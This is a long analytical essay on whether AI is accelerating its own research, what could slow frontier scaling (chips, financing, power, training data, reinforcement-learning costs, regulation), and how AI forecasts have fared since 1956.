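1. From overall progress to software. She treats capability as effective compute, so the growth rates of training compute and software efficiency add up. Training compute has not sped up, and better software has to supply all of the extra growth. If s is software's original share of the growth, software must now improve 1 + 1/s times as fast. This is 3 when s is a half and 2.5 when s is two thirds. Cotra's own estimate is 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
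2. From software to labour. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour, L, and computing for experiments, C, matter equally:

   rate of software progress ∝ L^0.5 · C^0.5

With C unchanged, a speed-up of 2 to 3 requires 2² to 3², or 4 to 9, times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. In the past, more hiring and more computers made up for this. The human workforce is still growing at roughly its old rate, so the help from AI has to keep increasing to hold progress at its new speed. After several months of faster progress, Cotra puts the figure at about 10, but says substantially more or less is plausible.

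Tenfold here means every researcher does ten days' work in one day, including the thinking, reading and writing. This is worth more than hiring ten times as many people, since a large team duplicates work and spends time on coordination.

The range for software in the first step looks reasonable, if a little low. Anson Ho's best guess is that algorithms improve tenfold a year. With training compute growing fivefold a year, the formula gives 2.7 at that rate and 3.5 if algorithms improve threefold.

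Cotra's second step depends on an assumption that is harder to check, which is that labour has an exponent of 0.5. In July Kwa (2026), also at METR, used an estimate of 0.55 by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which lowers the range from 4–9 to 3.5–7.4. An exponent of 0.4 would raise it to 6–16.

Kwa worked in the opposite direction, from what researchers produced. Anthropic had reported that each contributor merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time on code, and AI helped with nothing else, the standard formula gives

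8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

Kwa lowered this to about 2.5, because AI may write longer code for the same job and people may be producing code of little use. His estimate barely changed under different assumptions about how far extra code can make up for other work, but it did depend on how much longer AI makes the code. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when allowed to use AI, and a correction from the middle of that range brings the estimate close to 2.

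A rise from 2.5 in the spring to 10 in the autumn would be a fourfold increase in about five months. Code output also grew quickly, but it took six months to rise threefold, from 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025 to eight times in the second quarter. Kwa left out help with tasks other than coding, so the two estimates do not strictly conflict, but 10 still seems more likely to be too high than too low.

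Cotra finds support in informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who now put the speed-up at about twelvefold. Such reports have a poor record. Developers in METR's early-2025 trial thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents reported a median 3-fold gain in speed from AI tools but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work. When Anthropic's employees reported a fourfold gain in the spring, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that AI was as useful as everyone working at four times their normal speed.

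Most of Cotra's argument holds even if her final figure is wrong by a factor of two, because a fivefold speed-up instead of a tenfold one would still be far larger than the doubling of overall progress.

### Smarter researchers or more of them

The simple feedback equation uses a single number, A, to represent how good the AI is. Tadepalli objects that this makes quantity a substitute for quality. The equation implies that a large enough group of first-year computing students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

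Tadepalli therefore separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks AI can do, from progress in efficiency, the amount of research AI produces per unit of computing on those tasks. He asks whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of people and computers stayed fixed.

Efficiency alone is not enough, because the tasks that only people can do hold up the rest. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, then even unlimited AI labour can raise research to at most

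(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

times what the people could do alone. The constant σ measures how easily work on one task can replace work on another, and Tadepalli uses 0.61. The limit is then about six times when AI can do half the tasks and about 370 times when it can do 90%.

More capable AI would not be enough on its own to speed up research greatly, because the same computers would have to cover more and more tasks. If they can do only as much work as the human staff, automating every task would at most double the amount of research.

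Each kind of progress has its own return, like r in the equation above, and both returns must exceed 1 for the acceleration to sustain itself. Tadepalli estimated capability by combining METR's time horizons with the distribution of task lengths, and used published estimates of algorithmic progress for efficiency.

| Return to research | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
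| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

He then repeatedly drew random values for all the inputs from their likely ranges. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of the draws. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of them, so it is probably the tighter limit.

The central estimate for efficiency is 1.07, just above 1. In Tadepalli's model, each doubling of all past research eventually multiplies the growth rate by 2^(r−1), where r is the lower of the two returns. An r of 1.07 makes growth about 5% faster per doubling. At the top of the interval, 2.52, growth would become almost three times as fast, and at the bottom, 0.45, about a third slower. The 49% therefore includes many small accelerations as well as large ones.

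Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty, while knowing all the other inputs would remove only 24%. Existing estimates of this rate differ by a factor of ten. None of the draws with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress accelerated, compared with 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

Tadepalli's model counts only the computing that runs AI researchers, not the computing that experiments and training runs need. The 49% is therefore the chance of an acceleration if those needs do not limit progress.

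### Do experiments hold back faster researchers?

Waiting for experiments might limit how much AI can speed up its own development. Suppose a project spends half its time waiting for experiments, and nothing can shorten the wait. If AI makes the other half ten times as fast, the whole project takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original time, so it runs about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the other half took no time at all, the project would run only twice as fast.

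Cotra's formula gives a larger speedup. Under it, ten times the labour multiplies the rate of software progress by √10, or about 3.2, and more labour keeps raising the rate without limit. The formulas differ on whether researchers can use their extra time to find ways to use less computing, for instance by designing smaller experiments or stopping bad ones early.

METR's result counts against the strictest version of the objection. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that if computing were already a hard limit, more labour would have made little difference, yet progress roughly doubled without faster growth in compute. But he thinks it was always more plausible that computing would become a limit somewhat later, and the doubling does not rule that out. Some new methods may also work only at larger scales, as Gundlach and colleagues found with the transformer, so faster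 researchers would still have to wait for bigger computers. According to Davidson, METR saw no foreseeable bottlenecks, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

Davidson also considers whether improvements are getting harder to find. Some of the recent gains came from reinforcement learning and needed little extra effort, so research may yield slightly more progress than he had thought. He now considers a self-sustaining acceleration more likely, but concludes that it "could go either way". He expects automating AI research to make progress two to three times as fast even without such an acceleration.

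### Evidence from one company

Outsiders cannot check METR's conclusion. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could speed up other AI developers. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures and, according to Cotra, METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up. Publishing the redacted material might not settle the matter, since METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

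METR also depends on companies for access, and acknowledges that criticising redactions could lose it future invitations. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. However, METR had the right to disclose that redactions had been made, and did so. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes wishful thinking an unlikely explanation.

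The public data allow other readings. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell from 1.9-fold to 1.4-fold. Mowshowitz writes that one could argue from the public models alone that progress jumped once, when Anthropic's larger Mythos models arrived, with no lasting change of pace, but that the unreleased models rule this out. dprkay redrew the chart and found that a combination of the two, a jump with Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, matched the points quite well.

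A more serious challenge appears in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024. After METR's assessment, its pseudonymous author pointed out that the industry's acceleration in 2024 was really an acceleration at OpenAI, which introduced reasoning models that year. Anthropic's pace did not change until late 2025, when it roughly doubled, much as OpenAI's had, and Anthropic caught up. If AI assistance had doubled the pace a second time, the best models should now be improving at four times the original rate, and they are not. On this view, Anthropic simply benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI.

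That explanation accounts for the size and timing of the change without any feedback. METR accepts part of it, since it thinks other factors contributed in late 2025. The disagreement is about why Anthropic's progress is still fast a year later, and METR's reasons for its answer are redacted.

Similar access to OpenAI or Google would help test whether AI is speeding up its own development. Help from AI should double their pace again, while a delayed benefit from reinforcement learning should not. Mowshowitz endorses a proposal that Congress subpoena the unredacted evidence.

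### What feedback does to a trend line

If the feedback is strong, a forecast that extends the past trend will be too low. A forecaster who sees the first doubling in the r = 2 column take 12 months might assume that every later doubling will too. At the second doubling, after about 20 months, the true value is only 22% above the forecast, a gap that would be hard to notice in measures as rough as the AECI. After 34 months, the forecast shows a sevenfold increase, while the true increase is 32-fold.

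The error lasts until the loop needs something that better software cannot supply quickly, such as chips, power or money. Growth then slows towards the rate at which that input grows, and a forecaster who relies on the latest data makes the opposite mistake and overestimates progress. Extending a three-month doubling time for another year predicts a 16-fold rise, but the true rise is twofold if a bottleneck has brought the doubling time back to 12 months.

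If the feedback is weaker, the slope changes once and then stays the same, so a forecaster only needs to discard the data from before the change. The year of faster progress at Anthropic fits a single change of slope and the start of runaway progress equally well. Forecasters can't use earlier records to tell which is happening, because people did almost all of the research for nearly all of the seventy years since Dartmouth.

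## What could flatten the curve?

Training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and each larger training run needs more chips, money, electricity, buildings and training data. If one of these cannot grow as fast, developers have to use it more efficiently or accept slower growth.

### Chips

According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, when the success of ChatGPT set off a rush for Nvidia's H100 chip. There are signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI does not find them statistically significant, and they may only reflect a lull between two generations of chips.

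Frontier training compute has grown twice as fast as the supply of new chips:

5 / 2.5 = 2

The largest training run's share of each year's new capacity therefore doubles every year. The largest known run, for Grok 4 in 2025, used 200,000 chips, according to *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. The world bought AI chips equivalent to about 13 million H100s that year, so the run's share was roughly 1.5%. If that share kept doubling every year, it would reach 12% in 2028 and 48% in 2030, and in 2031 a single run would need nearly every AI chip sold that year.

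Longer training runs slow the growth in the number of chips needed at once. If runs keep getting 1.53 times as long each year, as they have since 2018, the share grows by about 30% a year instead of doubling. But developers can't lengthen runs much further, because a run that lasted several years would finish on outdated chips with outdated methods.

The leading companies will probably feel the shortage well before 2031, because they also need chips for experiments and for customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute was growing fourfold a year and the world's threefold. If the two companies started with a combined 20% and both grew at OpenAI's rate, their share would reach 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five,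 and from then on they could grow only as fast as the world's total.

Customers are also competing for the same chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for model output is growing roughly tenfold a year, while the capacity to supply it is growing 3.4-fold. These estimates are very uncertain, but the hourly price of renting a chip did rise by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

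A chip shortage would slow growth without stopping it. If frontier training compute grew only as fast as chip sales, it would double every nine months instead of every five, and its line on a logarithmic axis would be a little over half as steep. Chip supply could also grow faster. According to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026.

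### Money

The cost of training frontier models rises about 3.5-fold a year. Spending on AI chips and data centres as a whole was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of what the world produces. Once the leading developers have taken up the spare chips, Epoch AI expects that fourfold growth in their computing would require this total to more than double every year. With chips giving 1.49 times as much performance per dollar each year, the factor is

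4 / 1.49 ≈ 2.7

Spending would grow from $1 trillion in 2027 to $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, more than half of current US output. Only an extraordinary economic boom could pay for that.

In June Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, the companies doing most of the building, was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, the five as a group would have to draw on savings or borrow.

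Debt already pays for part of the build-out. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. To fund the chips, investors lend $34.5 billion to a company set up for the deal, which buys Google's TPUs, leases them to Anthropic for five years and repays the lenders from the lease payments. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of that protected debt pays 5.75% interest, compared with 8.5% on the unprotected debt. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit.

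A panel write-up in The Information concludes the opposite, that capital rather than computing has become the main bottleneck. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity can cost $50 billion. A builder who borrowed all of that would pay $3.5 billion a year in interest at 7%, or $7.5 billion at 15%. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that the data-centre company CoreWeave pays 7% on nearly all its debt, because most of its customers have top credit ratings, but that buyers of its ordinary bonds now want 15 to 16%.

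Both views can be true if lenders will still finance projects that a rich company guarantees but have grown wary of others. The build-out would then depend on a few guarantors.

Revenue is growing fast enough to explain the lenders' interest. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $47 billion by May 2026, about five times its level at the start of the year. According to Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026), the stock market valued the company at roughly $1.76 trillion when it went public in November, despite a reported net loss of $104 billion in nine months. Anthropic's computing bill for the first nine months of 2026 was closer to $20 billion, so most of that loss must have come from something else, and the loss is a poor guide to whether the business can pay for its chips.

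Growth would slow if revenue fell behind costs. Spending could also abruptly stop growing, because lenders can all decide to stop lending in the same month. A shortage of chips would not stop it so suddenly.

### Power and construction

Builders can put up a one-gigawatt data centre in about two years. A gigawatt is the output of a large power station, enough for roughly a million American homes. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips.

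Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record for power capacity doubled more slowly, every ten months, which implies that computing per watt grew by a factor of about 1.4 each year. Better chips therefore offset part of the growth in demand for electricity.

Since a site takes two years to build, the projects under way now give a rough forecast of 2028. The largest on Epoch AI's list is Meta's Hyperion, which should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. If the record kept doubling every seven months from November 2026, it would reach 6 million by then. With Hyperion as the largest site, it would double about every eleven months instead. But the list is incomplete, and sites can outgrow their plans. In June, for example, the list showed Colossus 2 reaching only 1.1 million.

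Developers can also get around a local shortage by building at several sites. Anthropic's programme uses five sites totalling 1.4 gigawatts, where the owners were already arranging power connections, permits and construction. Power and construction constraints mostly delay growth, because a company that cannot get a connection this year can usually get one later or somewhere else, at a higher price.

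### Human text and its substitutes

Language models learn first from text that people have written, and developers have been enlarging their training datasets about 2.5-fold a year. People do not write 2.5 times as much each year, so this growth has to end. The date depends little on how much text exists. At the current rate, developers will run out in two and a half years if they have used a tenth of the usable text, and in five years if they have used only a hundredth.

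If training text ran out, the last term in DeepMind's scaling formula, B/D^β, would stay constant. A larger model would still have a lower loss, but each increase in size would help less, and the loss could never fall below that term plus the constant E.

One substitute for human-written text is synthetic data, text that a model generates for training. A model can rephrase and recombine what people know, but a model that learns from unchecked output also learns the mistakes. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the answers, which avoids this problem and lets reinforcement learning draw on as many attempts as the developer can afford.

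This helps less when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in Newsroom America's example of choosing a new research direction. Reinforcement learning also uses computing inefficiently. Ord estimates that a model gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information from each unit of computing as it does when predicting text. A shortage of text would therefore slow progress most in work that no program can check, and elsewhere it would increase demand for chips.

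### A cheap gain that developers can make only once

Ord wrote his paper in November 2025 to explain why the gains from reinforcement learning had come so quickly, and why he thought they would soon get much more expensive. His main evidence was two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. They showed how the model's score on a mathematics competition changed as OpenAI used more computing for reinforcement learning, and as the model used more computing to answer each question.

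The score of o1 rose in a nearly straight line on a logarithmic axis with both reinforcement learning and computing per answer, but the line for reinforcement learning was half as steep. Using 100 times as much computing per answer raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%. Ord estimates that the same gain from reinforcement learning takes 10,000 times as much training. A later chart for o3, o1's successor, fits this estimate, as the score rose from about 26% to 88% when training increased 10,000-fold.

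Those increases were affordable because reinforcement learning was at first a tiny part of a model's cost. The table shows four tenfold increases, with the cost of pre-training (the initial training on text) set to 1.

| Reinforcement learning | Total training cost | Rise in total cost from the last tenfold step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 9% |
| 1 | 2 | 82% |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5-fold |
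| 100 | 101 | 9.2-fold |

The first two steps together less than double the cost of training. After that, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the cost nearly tenfold. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached the third row in July 2025, and Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind.

The shift to reinforcement learning also limits how fast training can scale. OpenAI went from o1 to o3 in about seven months, using ten times as much reinforcement learning. Once reinforcement learning takes up most of the training budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget. At fivefold growth a year, a tenfold increase takes 17 months.

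Ord's arithmetic about cost is hard to dispute. His estimate of the gains is weaker, because it rests on a few charts from one company and assumes that the methods won't change. If developers find ways to learn more from each attempt, they can achieve the same gains with less computing.

### Did growth slow in 2026?

One version of this argument predicted that in 2026 or 2027, time horizons would go back to doubling every seven months. Ord was more cautious in *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, expecting only a little slowing in 2026 and an appreciable amount in 2027 or later, because developers could still afford roughly two more tenfold increases.

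By November 2026 the main measures had not returned to the old pace. Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at 3.6 months. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was still rising by 14 points a year, and METR found that progress inside Anthropic had sped up.

However, a trend line fitted to several years of models responds slowly to a recent change, so comparing the end points is also useful. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 5.3 hours. Doubling every seven months would raise that to about 17 hours in a year, and doubling every 89 days, the rate METR estimated in January, would raise it to about 90. The best public models reached up to 27 hours, which is closer to the slower projection. But METR had moved to harder tasks in between, and the figure for Opus 4.5 could be wrong by a factor of two, so this comparison can't establish a slowdown either.

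Ord also pointed out that a test that ignores cost can hide an increase in it. If a developer raises a score by letting the model work ten times as long on each question, the chart shows progress but the customer pays more. He expected the gains to be smaller on work that developers don't train for. The slow growth that Naam found in real tasks at OpenAI between June and October 2026 fits Ord's expectation, though four months of data from one company is weak evidence.

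The prediction that the old pace would return in 2026 therefore looks wrong for work that a computer can check. The prediction for 2027 is still open. If it comes true, reinforcement learning will have slowed growth to the rate that total training compute allows, which is still exponential as long as compute grows exponentially.

### Is a third AI winter possible?

Investors could lose a lot of money. Ruchir Sharma, the chairman of Rockefeller International, argued in an October 2026 essay for *Foreign Affairs*, published in Chinese by Huxiu as *谁会刺破AI泡沫？* (2026) ("Who will burst the AI bubble?"), that the technology is real but the boom is fragile. He describes circular financing, in which large technology companies invest in AI developers that spend the money on the investors' services, so that both report growth. He expects leases and other obligations kept off the companies' balance sheets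 to add about $3 trillion of debt over ten years. In his account, a rise in long-term interest rates would end the boom because companies that need to keep borrowing could no longer afford to.

Nobody knows how high interest rates would have to go. Ma (2026), in *'How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?'*, quotes a market participant who could not say whether this was the breaking point "or another 25 or 50 basis points higher" (0.25 or 0.5 percentage points).

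The first AI winter began in the 1970s, when governments cut grants to a few laboratories whose results had disappointed them. The second began in the late 1980s, when companies found that expert systems cost too much to maintain. XCON, the industry's showpiece, and a related system together saved DEC only about $40 million a year. In May 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue was more than a thousand times that sum, unadjusted for inflation. Hundreds of millions of people use language models, and demand appears to be growing faster than supply. Customers therefore seem unlikely to decide, as they did in the 1980s, that the product isn't worth having.

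Debt is the new danger. A government that stops a grant loses nothing further, but a data-centre company that cannot repay its loans may have to sell its chips, and its lenders will then charge other borrowers higher interest. This kind of crash can happen even if the technology meets expectations, as long as revenue arrives after the repayments are due.

Such a crash would reduce investment, but AI's abilities depend on the chips in use, and chips keep working after their owner goes bankrupt. Suppose purchases of AI computing power have been growing 2.5-fold a year and performance per dollar keeps improving 1.49-fold a year. If no chips wear out, the world's total computing power for AI grows as follows.

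| Spending on AI chips | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing as before | 2.5× | 6.3× | 15.6× |
| Stays flat | 1.9× | 3.2× | 5.2× |
| Halves, then stays flat | 1.4× | 2.1× | 3.1× |
| Stops | 1× | 1× | 1× |

Even if spending halved, the stock of computing would grow by about 45% a year, close to the rate at which training compute grew before 2010. Researchers would also keep improving their methods. Speech recognition, translation and chess all advanced during the last AI winter.

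That precedent is less reassuring today because the chip market has changed. In the 1990s, AI researchers got faster computers because millions of other people were buying them. Today AI companies are the main customers for the most advanced chips, so a collapse in their spending would also weaken the incentive to develop better ones, and the yearly improvement of 1.49-fold might not continue. A third AI winter for investors is possible. AI's abilities would then improve much more slowly for several years, but they would stop improving entirely only if research stopped as well.

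### Slowing down on purpose

People can also decide to slow AI, and no curve fitted to past data can predict when they will. *Is AI a bubble?* (Henrikh, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei called in September 2026 for the industry to "pace the frontier" so that safety work could catch up, and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed within a week. The proposal would give independent evaluators a workplace inside each company and the right to publish. Such an agreement is hard to keep because a company that breaks it gains on those that don't.

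A law would bind all the companies in a country, and its effect would depend on what it restricted. If governments banned large training runs for a year but chip makers kept selling, developers would return with 2.5 times as much new capacity on the market and a year of improvements in methods. They could get most of the way back to the old trend in their first run or two, so the pause would delay progress by less than a year. A pause that also covered chip production would cause a delay closer to the full year.

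A permanent cap on the size of a training run would leave better algorithms as the only source of growth in effective compute. If algorithms improve threefold a year, effective compute would grow at that rate instead of 15-fold. The cap would also become less restrictive over time, because a model that needed the largest legal run in one year would need only a ninth of that compute two years later. Legislators would have to keep lowering the limit to keep models from becoming more capable. Of the causes in this section, only a ban that covered research as well as computing, and that every major country enforced, could stop the growth entirely.

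The US Congress slowed AI without trying to when it restricted military research funding in 1973. Local authorities can now have a similar effect because they decide on building permits. A photograph in *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous* (Minevich, 2026) shows people protesting against a CoreWeave data centre outside the municipal building in Kenilworth, New Jersey, that October. One refused permit only moves a data centre elsewhere, but if enough towns refused, builders would run short of sites with power.

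## How have forecasts of AI turned out since 1956?

Chip shortages, debt or new laws could flatten the curve, but nobody knows when. Many people have predicted dates for AI milestones anyway, and enough of those dates have passed to check the predictions. The field's founders expected far more progress over the next few decades than occurred, while most forecasters since 2025 have expected too little.

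### Ten years from 1957

In November 1957, about a year after the Dartmouth workshop, Herbert Simon gave a talk he had written with Allen Newell. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints long extracts from it. Simon said that machines could already think, learn and create, and that "in a visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He added four predictions for the next ten years. The table also lists well-known later forecasts by Simon, Marvin Minsky and I. J. Good.

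| Forecast | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer will be the world's chess champion | 1967 | 1997, when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | 1967 | True by 2026, or earlier on a loose reading of "important" |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer will write music that critics find beautiful | 1967 | No agreed date |
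| Simon and Newell, 1957: most theories in psychology will be programs, or statements about programs | 1967 | Has not happened |
| Simon, 1960: machines will be able to do any work a man can do | 1980 | Has not happened |
| Good, 1962: a machine will set off an explosion in science | 1978 | Did not happen by then |
| Minsky, 1967: the problem of creating AI will be "substantially solved" within a generation | 1990s | Did not happen by then |

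The theorem is hard to date because people disagree about what counts as important. W. Ross Ashby, who had visited the Dartmouth workshop, praised Herbert Gelernter's geometry program for a proof that he said the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. It was a proof that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus found that Pappus had published the same one in about AD 300. The Millennium Prize problem that AI solved in September 2026, however, is clearly important.

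Depending on the critic, Simon's prediction about music was either close to true when he made it or has never come true. A computer at the University of Illinois was already composing in the style of Palestrina, and a judge he considered competent had found the result interesting.

Histories often date Simon's remark about "any work that a man can do" to 1965, when it appeared in a book, but Muehlhauser dates it to 1960. Muehlhauser also doubts that Simon meant machines would match people in every respect, because Simon went on to list jobs in which people would keep their greatest comparative advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment. Comparative advantage determines which jobs are worth automating first, so people can keep a job even if a machine could do it. The list is therefore compatible with Simon's technical claim that by 1980 machines would be able to do any work a person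 can.

In 1962, Good's predicted date was 16 years away. In 1970, he moved it to about 1994, which was 24 years away.

One of the most extreme forecasts repeated in histories of AI may not be genuine. In November 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Minsky vehemently denied having said it. The reporter, Brad Darrach, called Alan Turing "Ronald" and described the robot Shakey hurrying from office to office, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky later said that at the time he had shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent machine would take between four and four hundred years. Muehlhauser found no record of either man saying anything like this before 1977. The *Life* quotation is too doubtful to count against Minsky, though the forecast he published in 1967 was wrong.

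### How widespread was the early optimism?

Muehlhauser checked many of the early predictions against the original texts for his 2016 study. He puts the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973, but found that the vast majority of early AI publications gave no timetable. Optimists may have been more willing to write down their expectations.

Claude Shannon, one of the four Dartmouth organisers, was more cautious. In 1963 he wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. He expected remarkable advances from heuristic programs within ten or twenty years, but nothing spectacular from simulated nerve cells unless neurophysiology made a breakthrough.

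Outsiders also questioned the founders' optimism. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky said an IBM 704 with more memory might be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs and said he was no expert on computers, asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long. A 2015 smartphone is about 2.9 million times as fast as an IBM 704.

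In the first known survey, from 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field predicted when computers would reach adult human intelligence. Of these, 27% expected it within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. The 50 years ended in 2022, so nearly three in five had guessed too early. But almost three quarters had expected to wait more than 20 years, which suggests that Simon and Minsky did not speak for the whole field.

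After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level machines as a medium-term prospect. Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about profitable expert systems.

### Dreyfus and Papert

Dreyfus (1965) wrote the most substantial critique of the time, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, for the RAND Corporation. He argued that early, dramatic success in AI repeatedly led to large claims and then to unexpected difficulties.

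Newell, Shaw and Simon announced a chess program in 1958, and a ten-year-old beginner beat it in 35 moves in October 1960. Gelernter wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but that did not happen. Five US government agencies spent about $16 million over ten years on machine translation, where the early progress came from solving the easy problems first.

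Dreyfus traced these failures to three human abilities that programs lacked. People have a "fringe consciousness", a vague awareness of a whole situation, so a chess player can notice a promising part of the board without examining every move. They can tell what is essential from what is accidental without trial and error. They can also cope with ambiguity without listing every possible meaning. He concluded that work requiring these abilities would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort".

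Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague at MIT, replied angrily in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He reported that a chess program had beaten Dreyfus while his paper was in press. His better argument was that Dreyfus treated computer chess as a yes-or-no question and drew conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of their first decade. Dreyfus never considered what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do.

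Dreyfus made the better forecast for the next few decades. Muehlhauser judges Dreyfus's criticisms of 1960s methods largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. But Papert's question was the right one for the longer run. Chess programs became world-class largely by searching more positions, and today's language models run on digital chips. Muehlhauser notes that Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with the methods of his day. His claim holds under that reading, but it no longer sets a limit on computers.

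Neither Dreyfus nor Papert had a measured rate of progress. Papert complained that Dreyfus had declared stagnation without asking how to measure progress, but in the same preface he asserted "steady progress" without giving a measurement.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) uses a database of 257 predictions made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, usually the midpoint of a range.

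The most common prediction was that AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years. It accounted for 21 of the 62 predictions labelled as expert (34%) and 13 of the 33 others (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed had a similar distribution. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts predicted no better than anyone else. They also tested a joke that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death, and found little support for it, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected lifespan.

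In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) reported discovering that Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and others rested on a spreadsheet error. The data had no column for expertise. They had used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority instead of, say, a model or an argument. Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec therefore counted as experts for some of their predictions and as non-experts for others. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong regrouped the predictions by profession.

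| Who made the prediction | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

People who had chosen to work on general intelligence were more optimistic about it than the other groups. The sample is also narrow. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 individual forecasts in an edited version came from the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, or people whom one blogger had interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

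The resemblance to failed predictions is weaker evidence than it looks, because a prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date had passed. The fifteen failed predictions therefore could not include a 1960s guess that AI was 75 years away. A 2010 prediction of AI in 16 to 25 years meant a date between 2026 and 2035. Forecasters' habit of saying "about twenty years" is good evidence that many of them were guessing, but it does not show that the latest ones guessed wrong.

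### Which trend to extend

The database has only three forecasts published between 1971 and 1992 that give a date for human-level AI, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. Both men extended the trend in computing power to estimate when computers would match the processing power of the brain.

Moravec's 1998 essay estimated that matching the human brain would take 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second). He multiplied his figure for the retina, 1,000 MIPS, by 100,000 because the brain is about 100,000 times as large. AI researchers' computers reached 1,000 MIPS in 2000, which left 16.6 doublings. They would reach 100 million MIPS in 2017 if their power doubled every 12 months, in 2025 if it doubled every 18 months, and in 2033 if it doubled every 24 months. Moravec expected cheap machines with this power in the 2020s.

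In a 2001 essay, Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, 200 times Moravec's figure. He still expected a thousand dollars to buy that much computing by about 2023, because he assumed that the doubling time would keep shrinking, but it did not. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, costs tens of thousands of dollars and performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. This speed is a twentieth of Kurzweil's figure but ten times Moravec's, so Moravec's hardware forecast was fairly good.

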